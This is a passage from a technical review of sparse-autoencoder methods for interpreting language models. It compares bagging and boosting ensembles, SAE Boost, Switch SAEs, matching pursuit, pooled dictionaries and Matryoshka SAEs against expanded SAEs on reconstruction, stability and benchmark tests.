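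On their own, the two SAEs in the bagged ensemble have squared errors of 9 and 0. The ensemble's error is lower than their average of 4.5 but higher than that of the better SAE. Halving $v$ harms only the reconstruction. The direction is still in the dictionary, and a researcher can check whether $v$ is present by checking whether its latent fires.

The boosting example assumes that the first SAE's latent for $u$ is perfect. If it isn't, the error contains the first SAE's mistakes as well as the missing features. In the earlier hedging example, a single latent tilted about 13 degrees from the parent direction $p$ towards the child direction $c$. When only the parent is present, the error is about $0.05p - 0.22c$, which points away from the child's direction. When both are present, the error is about $-0.17p + 0.73c$, which is close to the child's direction. A second SAE could therefore learn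 a latent close to the missing child, but it could also learn one for "parent without child", which only corrects the first SAE and may not match any feature in the language model.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Gadgil and colleagues justify both methods by splitting the expected error on an activation $a$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2 = \underbrace{\|a - \mathbb{E}\,\hat a\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat a - \mathbb{E}\,\hat a\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

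The expectation is over random seeds, with the training data held fixed. Bias is the error of the average reconstruction, and variance measures how much individual reconstructions differ from that average. Runs with different seeds are independent once the data is fixed, so averaging $J$ of them divides the variance by $J$ and leaves the bias unchanged.

A feature that only some runs find shows what remains. Suppose a share $q$ of seeds produce a latent for a feature with strength $s$, and the others miss it completely. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to everything else, the expected squared error from this feature is

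$$(1-q)^2 s^2 + \frac{q(1-q)\,s^2}{J}$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $s = 3$, the error is 4.5 for one SAE and approaches 2.25 as the ensemble grows. In a very large ensemble, the feature appears at half its true strength, and adding more SAEs doesn't change this. If no seed finds the feature, $q$ is zero and averaging doesn't help.

The same rule lets us estimate how much of a real SAE's error depends on the seed. For Pythia-160M, Gadgil and colleagues report a mean squared error of 33.0 for one SAE and 24.7 for eight averaged together. Solving for variance and bias gives about 9.4 and 23.5, so the seed accounts for roughly 29 percent of a single SAE's error. The same calculation gives 18 percent for GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and 77 percent for Gemma 2 2B. These differences may come from the SAEs' designs as much as from the models, since each model's SAEs had a different design.

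For boosting, Gadgil and colleagues bound the bias instead, using two assumptions. The first is that the ensemble's error on a new activation exceeds its average error on the training data by at most a constant $\varepsilon_G$. The second is that with enough rounds, the training error falls to at most a constant $\varepsilon_I$. Adding the two gives

$$\|a - \mathbb{E}\,\hat a_{\text{boost}}\|^2 \le \varepsilon_I + \varepsilon_G$$

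The bound follows almost immediately from the assumptions, as Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't specify how small the constants are, so it would hold even for an ensemble that reconstructs activations badly. The assumptions can fail if new text differs greatly from the training text, or if the SAEs are too constrained to fit the remaining error.

A simpler reason to expect boosting to reduce the training error is that a new SAE could always return zero and leave the error unchanged, so any useful training should improve on that. In the experiments, the error fell in each of the eight rounds. But this reasoning applies to any directions that fit the error, whether or not they are features.

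Both results concern reconstruction, not the recovery of true features. Gadgil and colleagues present them as motivation and leave identifying features to future work. Bias, as defined here, also doesn't include every failure that all runs share, since it can be zero even when absorption occurs.

### One extra SAE for specialised text

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, use a single boosting step to extend an existing SAE to a new kind of text. Their method, SAE Boost, freezes an SAE trained on general text and trains a small second SAE on specialised text, such as chemistry. The second SAE's target is the frozen SAE's error, but its encoder reads the original activation:

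$$\hat e = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\, \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right) \approx a - \hat a$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat a + \hat e$. Both encoders read the same input, so the two SAEs can run at the same time and together form one ordinary SAE with a few more latents. The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing unless one of its latents fires.

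Koriagin and colleagues tested SAE Boost on layer 24 of two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the added SAE on a billion tokens of each kind of text. It had 1,024 latents, about five of which fired on each token. In the table, cross-entropy measures how badly the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the model's activation, so lower is better.

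| Text | Language model | Explained variance | Cross-entropy | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 47 → 52 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 | 52 → 57 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 | 57 → 62 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 | 54 → 59 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 | 56 → 61 |
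| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 | 55 → 60 |

Russian on Qwen improved the most of these, though Japanese improved even more, from 0.348 to 0.695. Five other European languages rose from 0.51–0.57 to 0.73–0.75. On general text, explained variance and cross-entropy changed by less than 1 percent.

The improvement on specialised text is large, but other ways of adding latents achieve similar improvements. Koriagin and colleagues compared four methods on Qwen. "Extended SAE" adds 1,024 latents to the frozen dictionary and trains only those latents, using the ordinary reconstruction loss. Their version of stitching retrains the whole SAE on the new text, then copies the 1,024 latents that changed most into the original SAE. The table shows explained variance, with L0 in brackets for the specialised text.

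| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.774 (61) | 0.719 |
| Extended SAE | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.774 (64) | 0.708–0.716 |
| Stitching | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.703 (57) | 0.702–0.719 |
| Retraining the whole SAE | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.850 (50) | 0.448–0.517 |

Extended SAE matched or slightly beat SAE Boost on the specialised text, but it used more active latents and lost a little performance on general text. Training on the error therefore seems to reduce the number of active latents needed, rather than reveal much that ordinary training would miss. Retraining the whole SAE explained far more of the specialised text but less of the general text, so 1,024 extra latents don't capture everything in the specialised text.

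Allowing more of the added latents to fire helps only modestly. On the UN debates, raising the number from five to 50 increased explained variance from 0.774 to 0.798, while L0 rose from 61 to 106. With three specialised SAEs attached at once, explained variance was 0.711 on chemistry, 0.714 on Russian and 0.770 on the UN debates, and it stayed above 0.71 on general text. However, added SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31 percent.

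The new latents look different from the old ones. For a latent about hydrogen chemistry, the three most similar latents in the frozen SAE concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. In an automated interpretability test, the chemistry latents scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.67 for the frozen SAE's latents, but the two groups were tested on different text, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

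SAE Boost's gains probably come more from the change of text than from the second SAE. Common concepts are more likely to get their own latents, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, and chemistry concepts are far more common in chemistry texts. Gadgil and colleagues train their later SAEs on the same text as the first, so a rare concept is still rare in round eight. SAE Boost's gains are therefore not evidence that repeated training on the same data finds rare features.

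### Choosing one SAE for each input

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a dictionary among several small SAEs called experts, but use only one of them on each activation. A small network called a router computes a probability $p_i(a)$ for each expert and picks the most probable one, $i^*$. The output is

$$\hat a = p_{i^*}(a)\, E_{i^*}(a - b) + b$$

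where $E_i$ is a TopK SAE without biases and $b$ is a bias that all the experts share. The experts and the router train together. An extra term in the loss encourages the router to send a similar number of activations to each expert.

Switch SAEs are designed to save computing power. With $N$ experts, the encoder computes only one $N$th of the latents for each activation. On GPT-2, they often matched a TopK SAE's reconstruction error with about a tenth of the training compute.

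At equal width, however, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs. The gap was small for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 (an explained variance of 0.987 against 0.989) and larger for the MLP output (0.733 against 0.782). Duplicate latents are a likely cause. If a feature occurs in activations that go to different experts, each expert needs its own latent for it. In Switch SAEs, between 5 and 10 percent of latents had a near copy (a cosine similarity above 0.9), whereas a TopK SAE had almost none. Naive bagging also produces copies, but the ensemble adds them together, while a Switch SAE uses only the copy in the chosen expert.

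In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that, at equal compute, a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each did no better than one TopK SAE with 768 latents. Mudide and colleagues had found a more favourable result at equal compute with 24,576 latents per expert, so the size of the experts may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues propose a design that instead activates at least two experts and chooses the strongest latents across all of them. It also amplifies the differences between encoder vectors within each expert. They report 24 percent lower error and 99 percent less redundancy than earlier designs of this kind.

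### Using one dictionary several times

Matching pursuit, the SAE design that reconstructed best but recovered features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*, also works through the error step by step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduced it for SAEs, based on an algorithm from 1993. Boosting gives each round a new dictionary, but matching pursuit returns to the same one and picks a single latent at each step:

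$$i_t = \arg\max_i\, f_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (f_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, f_{i_t}$$

where $r_0$ is the activation and every direction $f_i$ has length one. If a latent is picked more than once, its strengths add up. A TopK SAE, by contrast, chooses all its active latents at once, as the related paper *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

Each step makes the remaining error perpendicular to the direction just used and reduces the error's squared length by $(f_{i_t} \cdot r_t)^2$, so more steps never make the reconstruction worse. Researchers can also change the number of active latents without retraining.

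Working in steps helps in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, where a ReLU encoder missed feature 2. The activation was (1.5, 0.87), with feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. Matching pursuit first picks latent 1 at strength 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.87). Latent 2's reading rises from zero to 0.75, so the second step picks it. The remainder is a quarter of the original activation, so each repeat of the two steps adds a quarter as much to each strength as the one before. The total strengths approach the true values of 2 and 1.

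This example starts with the correct dictionary, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary. Costa and colleagues tested learning on 20 artificial concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but made the children of one parent point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the structure between and within levels, as long as the children's directions weren't too similar. It also explained more variance at equal sparsity on four vision models. Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for studying hierarchies, not as a generally better SAE.

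Results on language models are less encouraging. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that matching pursuit improved reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B, but its latents were worse at detecting labelled concepts and training took much longer. *SynthSAEBench* suggests an explanation: a flexible encoder can use the interference between features to reduce the error without learning the features themselves. Boosting might have the same weakness, since its later SAEs also fit the error left by earlier ones, but the benchmark didn't include it.

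## Do ensembles beat a single autoencoder of the same total size?

An ensemble of eight SAEs has eight times as many latents as each member, so it will probably do better than one member on some measures. Comparing the ensemble with an expanded SAE, a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble, is a harder test. Gadgil and colleagues first compared their ensembles only with one member, which they call the base SAE. They added the comparison with the expanded SAE in the version published at ICML 2026.

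### Reconstruction and stability

The main comparison covers three language models, each with a different SAE design: ReLU for GELU-1L, TopK for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and JumpReLU for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each base SAE has about 16,000 latents, so the ensembles and the expanded SAEs have about 130,000. Gadgil and colleagues trained the SAEs on 800 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and tested them on another 7 million. They repeated each experiment five times.

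The stability score is each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other four runs, averaged over all latents.

| Model | Measure | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Explained variance | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | Explained variance | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
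| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.705 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.677 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.581 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

Boosting gave the most accurate reconstructions of activations on all three models. Its squared error was 30 percent lower than the expanded SAE's on GELU-1L, 81 percent lower on Pythia-160M and 90 percent lower on Gemma. Bagging reconstructed activations better than the expanded SAE only on Gemma, although Gadgil and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that ensembling improves reconstruction compared with an expanded SAE.

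Both kinds of ensemble were far more stable than the expanded SAE. They scored between 0.58 and 0.75, against 0.20 to 0.37.

Another measure, connectivity, is the share of pairs of latents that never fire on the same token. Boosting and the expanded SAE had similar scores, from 0.945 to 0.993. Bagging almost exactly matched the base SAE, as one would expect if its members largely repeat one another. A high score is hard to interpret because a latent that never fires also raises it.

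### How many latents can fire

SAEs should have similar numbers of active latents for a fair comparison of reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues gave the expanded SAE the same target L0 as the boosting ensemble. They didn't match it to bagging because duplicate latents inflate bagging's L0, and the expanded SAE couldn't reach that L0 even with a very weak sparsity penalty.

Boosting therefore beat the expanded SAE at roughly equal sparsity. Bagging's win on Gemma is less clear, because the bagging ensemble had more active latents than the boosting ensemble, and so more than the expanded SAE.

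Reconstruction is a poor test on Pythia-160M because up to 1,024 latents can fire on an activation with only 768 dimensions. A dictionary with one latent for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values would reconstruct every activation exactly. It would need only 1,536 latents, with at most 768 active at a time, but it would reveal nothing about concepts. The difference between 0.987 and 0.998 is therefore little evidence that boosting found more features.

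Gadgil and colleagues respond to the concern about density with an automated interpretability test, in which a language model explains each latent. On GELU-1L, boosting scored 0.863, bagging 0.738 and the expanded SAE 0.714, although bagging's 95 percent confidence interval was ±0.147. The differences were small on the other two models, with all three methods scoring between 0.852 and 0.857 on Pythia-160M and between 0.799 and 0.814 on Gemma. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's total L0 is not a reliable guide to how interpretable its latents are.

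These scores are evidence that later rounds of boosting fit more than noise, since seven-eighths of the ensemble's latents come from those rounds. But the test scores each latent separately, and a researcher who wants to know what the model represents on a single token still has to read hundreds of active latents. Heap and colleagues also warned that latents from a network with random weights can score high.

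Gadgil and colleagues also compared explanations from the first and last SAE in each ensemble. In the boosting ensemble for Pythia-160M, a latent in the first SAE responds to general programming and technical terms, and one in the last SAE responds to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". They suggest that boosting moves from broad concepts to specific ones. The GELU-1L examples fit this pattern less well, since the first SAE has a latent for the word "where" and the last has one for technical terms and symbols in equations. The pattern is tentative because there is only one pair of examples for each model.

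### Why the expanded SAE looks so unstable

The differences in stability scores mostly come from dictionary width. A boosting ensemble is about as stable as one base SAE on all three models, so boosting itself adds almost no stability. The ensembles score well because each member has 16,000 latents instead of 130,000.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls with width, and other studies also find that smaller dictionaries usually overlap more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93 percent of latents matched between seeds for an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on whole sentences. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a strict threshold of 0.9 and counts only latents that fired in training. By this measure, SAEs with 2,048 latents reached 31 percent overlap between seeds after about 100 million activations,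 while SAEs with 16,384 latents reached only 20 percent after twice as many. On Pythia-160M itself, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average matched similarity of 0.78 for TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 32.

Bagging scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than the base SAE. At least part of this gain follows from the formula. For a latent in a base SAE, the closest counterpart is chosen from among the latents of four other SAEs, but for a latent in a bagging ensemble it is chosen from those of 32, because each of the other four runs has eight members. Extra candidates can raise the maximum but not lower it, and they don't make the latents more reproducible.

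Width alone probably doesn't explain how badly the expanded SAEs did. A useful reference point is the score that random directions would get. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of about 516,000 such values, the number of latents in four other expanded SAEs, is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above zero. For Pythia-160M this gives

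$$\frac{4.7}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.17$$

The expanded SAE's stability was 0.204, barely higher than the score for random directions. It would score the same if about 7 percent of its latents matched as well as the base SAE's latents do and the rest pointed in random directions. On GELU-1L, the expanded SAE scored 0.372, compared with about 0.21 for random directions. On Gemma, it scored 0.268, compared with about 0.10.

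Dead latents could produce a result like this. A latent that never fires usually receives little or no training, so its direction can stay close to its random starting point. Jedryszek and Crook leave out such latents when they measure agreement, counting only those whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Gadgil and colleagues include every latent in their formula, and none of their tables gives the number of dead ones.

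The high L0 is another likely cause. When an SAE can combine more directions than the space has dimensions, many sets of directions reconstruct the data well, and training does little to favor any one of them. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when more latents could fire, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Matching the expanded SAE's L0 to the ensemble's total makes the reconstruction comparison fairer but the stability comparison less fair, because each member of the Pythia ensemble activates only 128 latents at a time, while the expanded SAE can activate up to 1,024.

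The expanded SAE may also have been less carefully tuned. Gadgil and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, sparsity penalties and widths for the base SAEs on GELU-1L, and a range of sparsity settings on the two larger models, but they describe only the L0 target for the expanded SAE. Wider SAEs can need longer training and stronger measures against dead latents, as Peng and colleagues found with their widest SAE. Longer training also increases agreement between seeds.

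A fairer test of stability would count only live latents and train the expanded SAE for longer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a classifier to predict which latents are stable from six statistics that don't depend on the dictionary's width. The same classifier could in principle score an ensemble's members and an expanded SAE without many extra training runs.

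### One latent or several for each concept

Concept detection is closer to what researchers want from an SAE. Gadgil and colleagues tested it on four datasets: product reviews labeled positive or negative, code labeled by programming language, news articles labeled by topic, and European Parliament documents labeled by language. They averaged each latent's strength over a text and picked the latent whose average differed most between texts with and without the concept. They then trained a simple classifier on that latent and measured its accuracy on new texts.

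The main experiment used SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with 100 million tokens, and the appendix repeats it on the two larger models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Latents used | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 75.0% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | not reported | not reported | 77.0% | 78.7% |
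| Pythia-70M | 5 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 79.7% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 78.2% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 80.1% |

With one latent, bagging had the best average on all three models, but on most individual datasets its confidence interval overlapped with the expanded SAE's. The intervals were separate in four of twelve cases, two on Pythia-160M and two on Gemma, and bagging was better in all four. Boosting's interval was separate from the expanded SAE's in three of twelve cases, and boosting was better in all three. On Pythia-70M, both methods' intervals overlapped with the expanded SAE's on every dataset.

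The expanded SAE is also a weak baseline on this task, because on average it did worse than a base SAE with an eighth as many latents. The largest gain was on Gemma, where bagging identified the language of parliamentary documents with 87.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.8 percent for the expanded SAE. The base SAE reached 83.5 percent, so much of the gap comes from the expanded SAE doing worse than the base SAE. Feature splitting is a plausible reason, since a wide SAE may divide a broad concept such as "German text" among several latents.

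Bagging's advantage with a single latent probably arises because the test uses the best latent from eight SAEs. These are ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds, so each may have a latent for positive reviews, and some of those latents will detect them better than others. Averaging the reconstructions doesn't contribute, because dividing every latent's strength by eight doesn't change which latent separates the texts best. A researcher could get the same benefit by training eight SAEs and using the best latent from any of them, without combining their outputs.

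Choosing more latents helps bagging much less than boosting, because the added latents may be near copies of the first. On Pythia-70M, going from one latent to five raised bagging's average accuracy by 3 points and boosting's by 9. With five latents, bagging fell well behind even the base SAE, which has no copies from other runs that could be chosen in place of different latents.

In boosting, later SAEs train only on what earlier ones failed to reconstruct, so their latents are more likely to add information. But the first SAE has already captured much of the signal for a common concept, and later latents should activate more weakly because the remaining error is smaller. A test that picks the latent with the largest difference in activation strength will therefore often choose one from the first SAE, which is a base SAE. This would explain why boosting and the base SAE had almost the same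 accuracy with one latent on both Pythia models.

Gadgil and colleagues recommend bagging when a concept should correspond to one latent, and boosting when a researcher can use several. The second recommendation has less support, because with five latents boosting was only about half a percentage point better than the expanded SAE and the base SAE.

### Removing gender cues

Another test measures whether researchers can use an SAE to remove an unwanted cue. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two professions apart from short biographies, using biased examples such as male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then rely on gender instead of profession. They set the 20 latents most associated with gender to zero, trained a new classifier and tested it on balanced data. The score is

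$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after the change, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the change removed the whole effect of the bias, and a negative score means that it made the classifier worse.

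On Pythia-70M, boosting had the highest score for all four pairs of professions, but its confidence interval overlapped with that of the expanded SAE for every pair. Boosting's best score was 0.066, for professors and nurses, compared with 0.047 for the expanded SAE and 0.021 for bagging. Even there, boosting closed less than 7 percent of the gap.

The results on the larger models are more varied. The table shows averages over the four pairs.

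| Model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.648 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.024 | −0.037 | 0.045 | 0.180 |

On Gemma, boosting's scores ranged from 0.594 for professors and nurses to −0.528 for architects and journalists. The second score was worse than any other method's.

Gadgil and colleagues attribute bagging's poor result on Pythia-70M to duplicate latents. If each of the eight members has its own copy of every gender latent, setting 20 latents to zero removes only two or three distinct ones. The classifier can still get gender information from the rest. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why bagging beat the expanded SAE on three of four pairs on Pythia-160M, where the limit was also 20.

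*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit of the SAEBench tests, recommends against using this test to evaluate SAEs at all. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when Chanin set ten latents to zero. When he set 50 or more to zero, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. For two of four SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the score also fell during training, even with only ten latents set to zero. Gadgil and colleagues set 20 to zero, so boosting's lead here is weak evidence that it isolates concepts better.

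Chanin found single-latent concept detection more reliable because its scores correlated fairly strongly with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. However, the most dependable version of that test uses 113 datasets, while Gadgil and colleagues used four.

### Absorption and the remaining benchmarks

The appendix of the ensembling paper reports four more SAEBench scores. One of these, the loss score, measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Boosting scored 1.0000 on Pythia-160M and Gemma, compared with about 0.978 for the expanded SAEs, as expected from boosting's near-perfect reconstruction.

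RAVEL tests whether changing an SAE's latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others. On Pythia-70M, all the methods scored within 0.0003 of one another. On Gemma, bagging scored 0.763, boosting 0.752 and the expanded SAE 0.747.

Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one category to zero and checks whether only that category's classifier fails. The expanded SAE did best on Pythia-160M and Gemma. Bagging scored only 0.016 on Gemma, compared with 0.138 for the expanded SAE, probably because of its duplicates again. Chanin's audit also advises against this test, so neither result is strong evidence.

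The paper's main text leaves out absorption, but the appendix gives absorption rates for Gemma of 0.60 percent for the base SAE, 0.39 percent for bagging, 0.23 percent for the expanded SAE and 0.20 percent for boosting. The difference between boosting and the expanded SAE is well within the confidence intervals.

This is some evidence that ensembles reduce absorption compared with a single member. Bagging probably does so because latents from different runs miss different words. But the rates are so low that there was little absorption to remove. Zhang and colleagues found rates above 20 percent in wide, sparse TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model, though they defined absorption differently. Absorption normally gets worse with width, yet the expanded SAE absorbed less than the base SAE, probably because its L0 was higher. A higher L0 could also explain the result for boosting. An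 experiment at a lower L0, where absorption is common, would be a better test.

Only one model has absorption results. SAEBench advises against running the absorption test on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, because they may not be able to spell. Gadgil and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Pythia-160M because its SAEs had too few latents for first letters.

### Training and running costs

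Ensembles took longer to train than the expanded SAE on every model. The table shows how many hours Gadgil and colleagues needed to train each on one GPU.

| Model | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Pythia-160M | 29 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60 | 89 | 125 |

Boosting took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long to train as the expanded SAE. Given the same computing time, the expanded SAE could have trained for longer, which would probably have narrowed the gap in stability.

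Ensembles also seem slower to run. On Gemma, one batch took about 0.3 seconds on average with the expanded SAE, 1.4 seconds with bagging and 1.6 seconds with boosting. The timings varied widely, and Gadgil and colleagues consider the difference unimportant in practice. That view is reasonable for a small study, but a fourfold or fivefold difference could matter to someone who wants to search billions of tokens for examples of each latent.

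### Do the ensembles contain more of the model's features?

None of these measurements shows how many features an ensemble finds that an expanded SAE misses. A direct test would count how many concepts from a long labelled list, including rare ones, have a good latent in each dictionary. Anthropic did something similar with London boroughs when it compared SAEs of different widths. The four concept detection datasets are unsuitable for this test because sentiment, news topics and widely used languages are the kind of common concepts that a base SAE already represents. For example, the base SAE's best single latent identified the language of a parliamentary document with 94 percent accuracy on both Pythia models.

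The first version of the paper came a little closer by counting the latents whose cosine similarity to every other latent in the ensemble was below 0.7. Boosting produced more of these than bagging. This confirms that boosting avoids duplicates, but 130,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would get a perfect score, since no two of them would be likely to reach a similarity of 0.7.

Synthetic data would allow an exact count of the true features recovered, but Gadgil and colleagues used none, and *SynthSAEBench* doesn't include boosting. Better reconstruction may come without better recovery, since Plascencia found SAEs that reconstructed synthetic activations almost perfectly while most of their latents remained far from the true features.

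Gadgil and colleagues also tested only models with up to 2 billion parameters, studied one layer of each, and stopped at eight SAEs because most measures had begun to level off. Those measures were reconstruction and similar scores, so the levelling off doesn't show that a ninth SAE would find no new features. Paulo and Belrose were still finding new latents in their ninth run.

As of December 2026, no other group seems to have repeated the comparison with an expanded SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues came closest to a larger ensemble when they pooled latents from many seeds, but they used the pool to build a single SAE with 16,384 latents instead of adding the SAEs' outputs.

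## Can one dictionary of ordinary size recover what an ensemble does?

Naive bagging produces a large dictionary with many nearly identical latents. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid these duplicates by picking latents from many runs and building one SAE of the usual size from them. Other researchers train a single SAE but change its loss or structure to prevent particular failures, such as absorption.

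### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues started from TopK SAEs that they had trained with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. They then:

1. went through the latents of all the source SAEs in order, adding each one to a pool unless its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent already there;
2. estimated how often each pooled latent reappears across the source SAEs;
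3. started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents, which is the width of one source SAE;
4. trained the new SAE on about 2 million tokens.

The final training is very short, since each source SAE had trained on a billion tokens. Almost all of the compute goes into training the source SAEs, but the method doesn't need many of them. With four, most of the selected latents were already highly reproducible, and larger pools further reduced the share of unstable ones.

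The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE (about 0.89) and had a much smaller share of unstable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues selected the least reproducible latents instead, the resulting SAE explained less variance than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. A random selection from the pool explained almost as much variance as the ordinary SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't depend on choosing the most reproducible latents.

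They also ran four SAEBench tests. The last column of the table shows how far apart two scores must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. These thresholds come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which reran each test on one Gemma Scope SAE to calculate them.

| Test | Ordinary TopK SAE | Pooled SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.035 |
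| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (20 latents) | 0.269 | 0.258 | 0.031 (10 latents) |
| Targeted probe perturbation (20 latents) | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.083 (50 latents) |

The pooled SAE beats an ordinary one by more than the threshold only on interpretability, though thresholds for GPT-2 may differ. On the other three tests, it is about as good as an ordinary one. The gain in interpretability is unsurprising, because stable latents in the source SAEs were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect interpretability score.

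Changing the loss of a single SAE worked less well. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors along directions in which activations vary little. This reduced the share of unstable latents but made reconstruction much worse.

### What the pooled dictionary leaves out

The pooled SAE is no wider than one source SAE, so every latent it gains from another run takes the place of one that it would otherwise have had. A rough calculation shows how many change. In one run, about 8,520 latents are stable, 1,640 are unstable and 6,220 fall in between. Suppose that each latent stands for a fixed direction that appears in a share $p$ of runs, and that the middle group is spread evenly over values of $p$ from 0.05 to 0.95. A direction with $p = 0.5$ is missing from half the runs, so there are twice as many such directions in total as in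 any one run. The number of distinct directions with a share of at least $t$ is then

$$N(t) \approx 8{,}520 + \int_t^{0.95} \frac{6{,}220}{0.9\,p}\,dp = 8{,}520 + 6{,}910 \,\ln\frac{0.95}{t}$$

This reaches 16,384 when $t$ is about 0.3. Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar figure for one of their pooled SAEs, whose least reproducible latents started with a reappearance probability of around 0.3. On these assumptions, a typical run already contains about 13,000 of the selected directions. Pooling adds about 3,400 that the run missed and drops about 3,400 rarer ones that it found.

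The pooled SAE therefore contains some directions that a single run lacks, but many other runs find them. By the same reasoning, 96 runs contain more than 30,000 distinct unstable directions, and the selection drops them all. If most of these are only different axes for the same region of activation space, little is lost. But the selection would also drop any rare feature that few runs find, perhaps including the one behind Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court latent.

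Pooling thus makes a dictionary more reliable but not more complete. It also doesn't correct errors that occur in every run. The new SAE is trained with the same TopK loss as its sources, so training still favors absorbing parent features. None of Gerasimov and colleagues' four tests measures absorption.

### How nested dictionaries protect parent features

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption directly. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested dictionaries, each made of the first $m$ latents, to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. The loss adds up their errors:

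$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| a - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i f_i \Big\|_2^2$$

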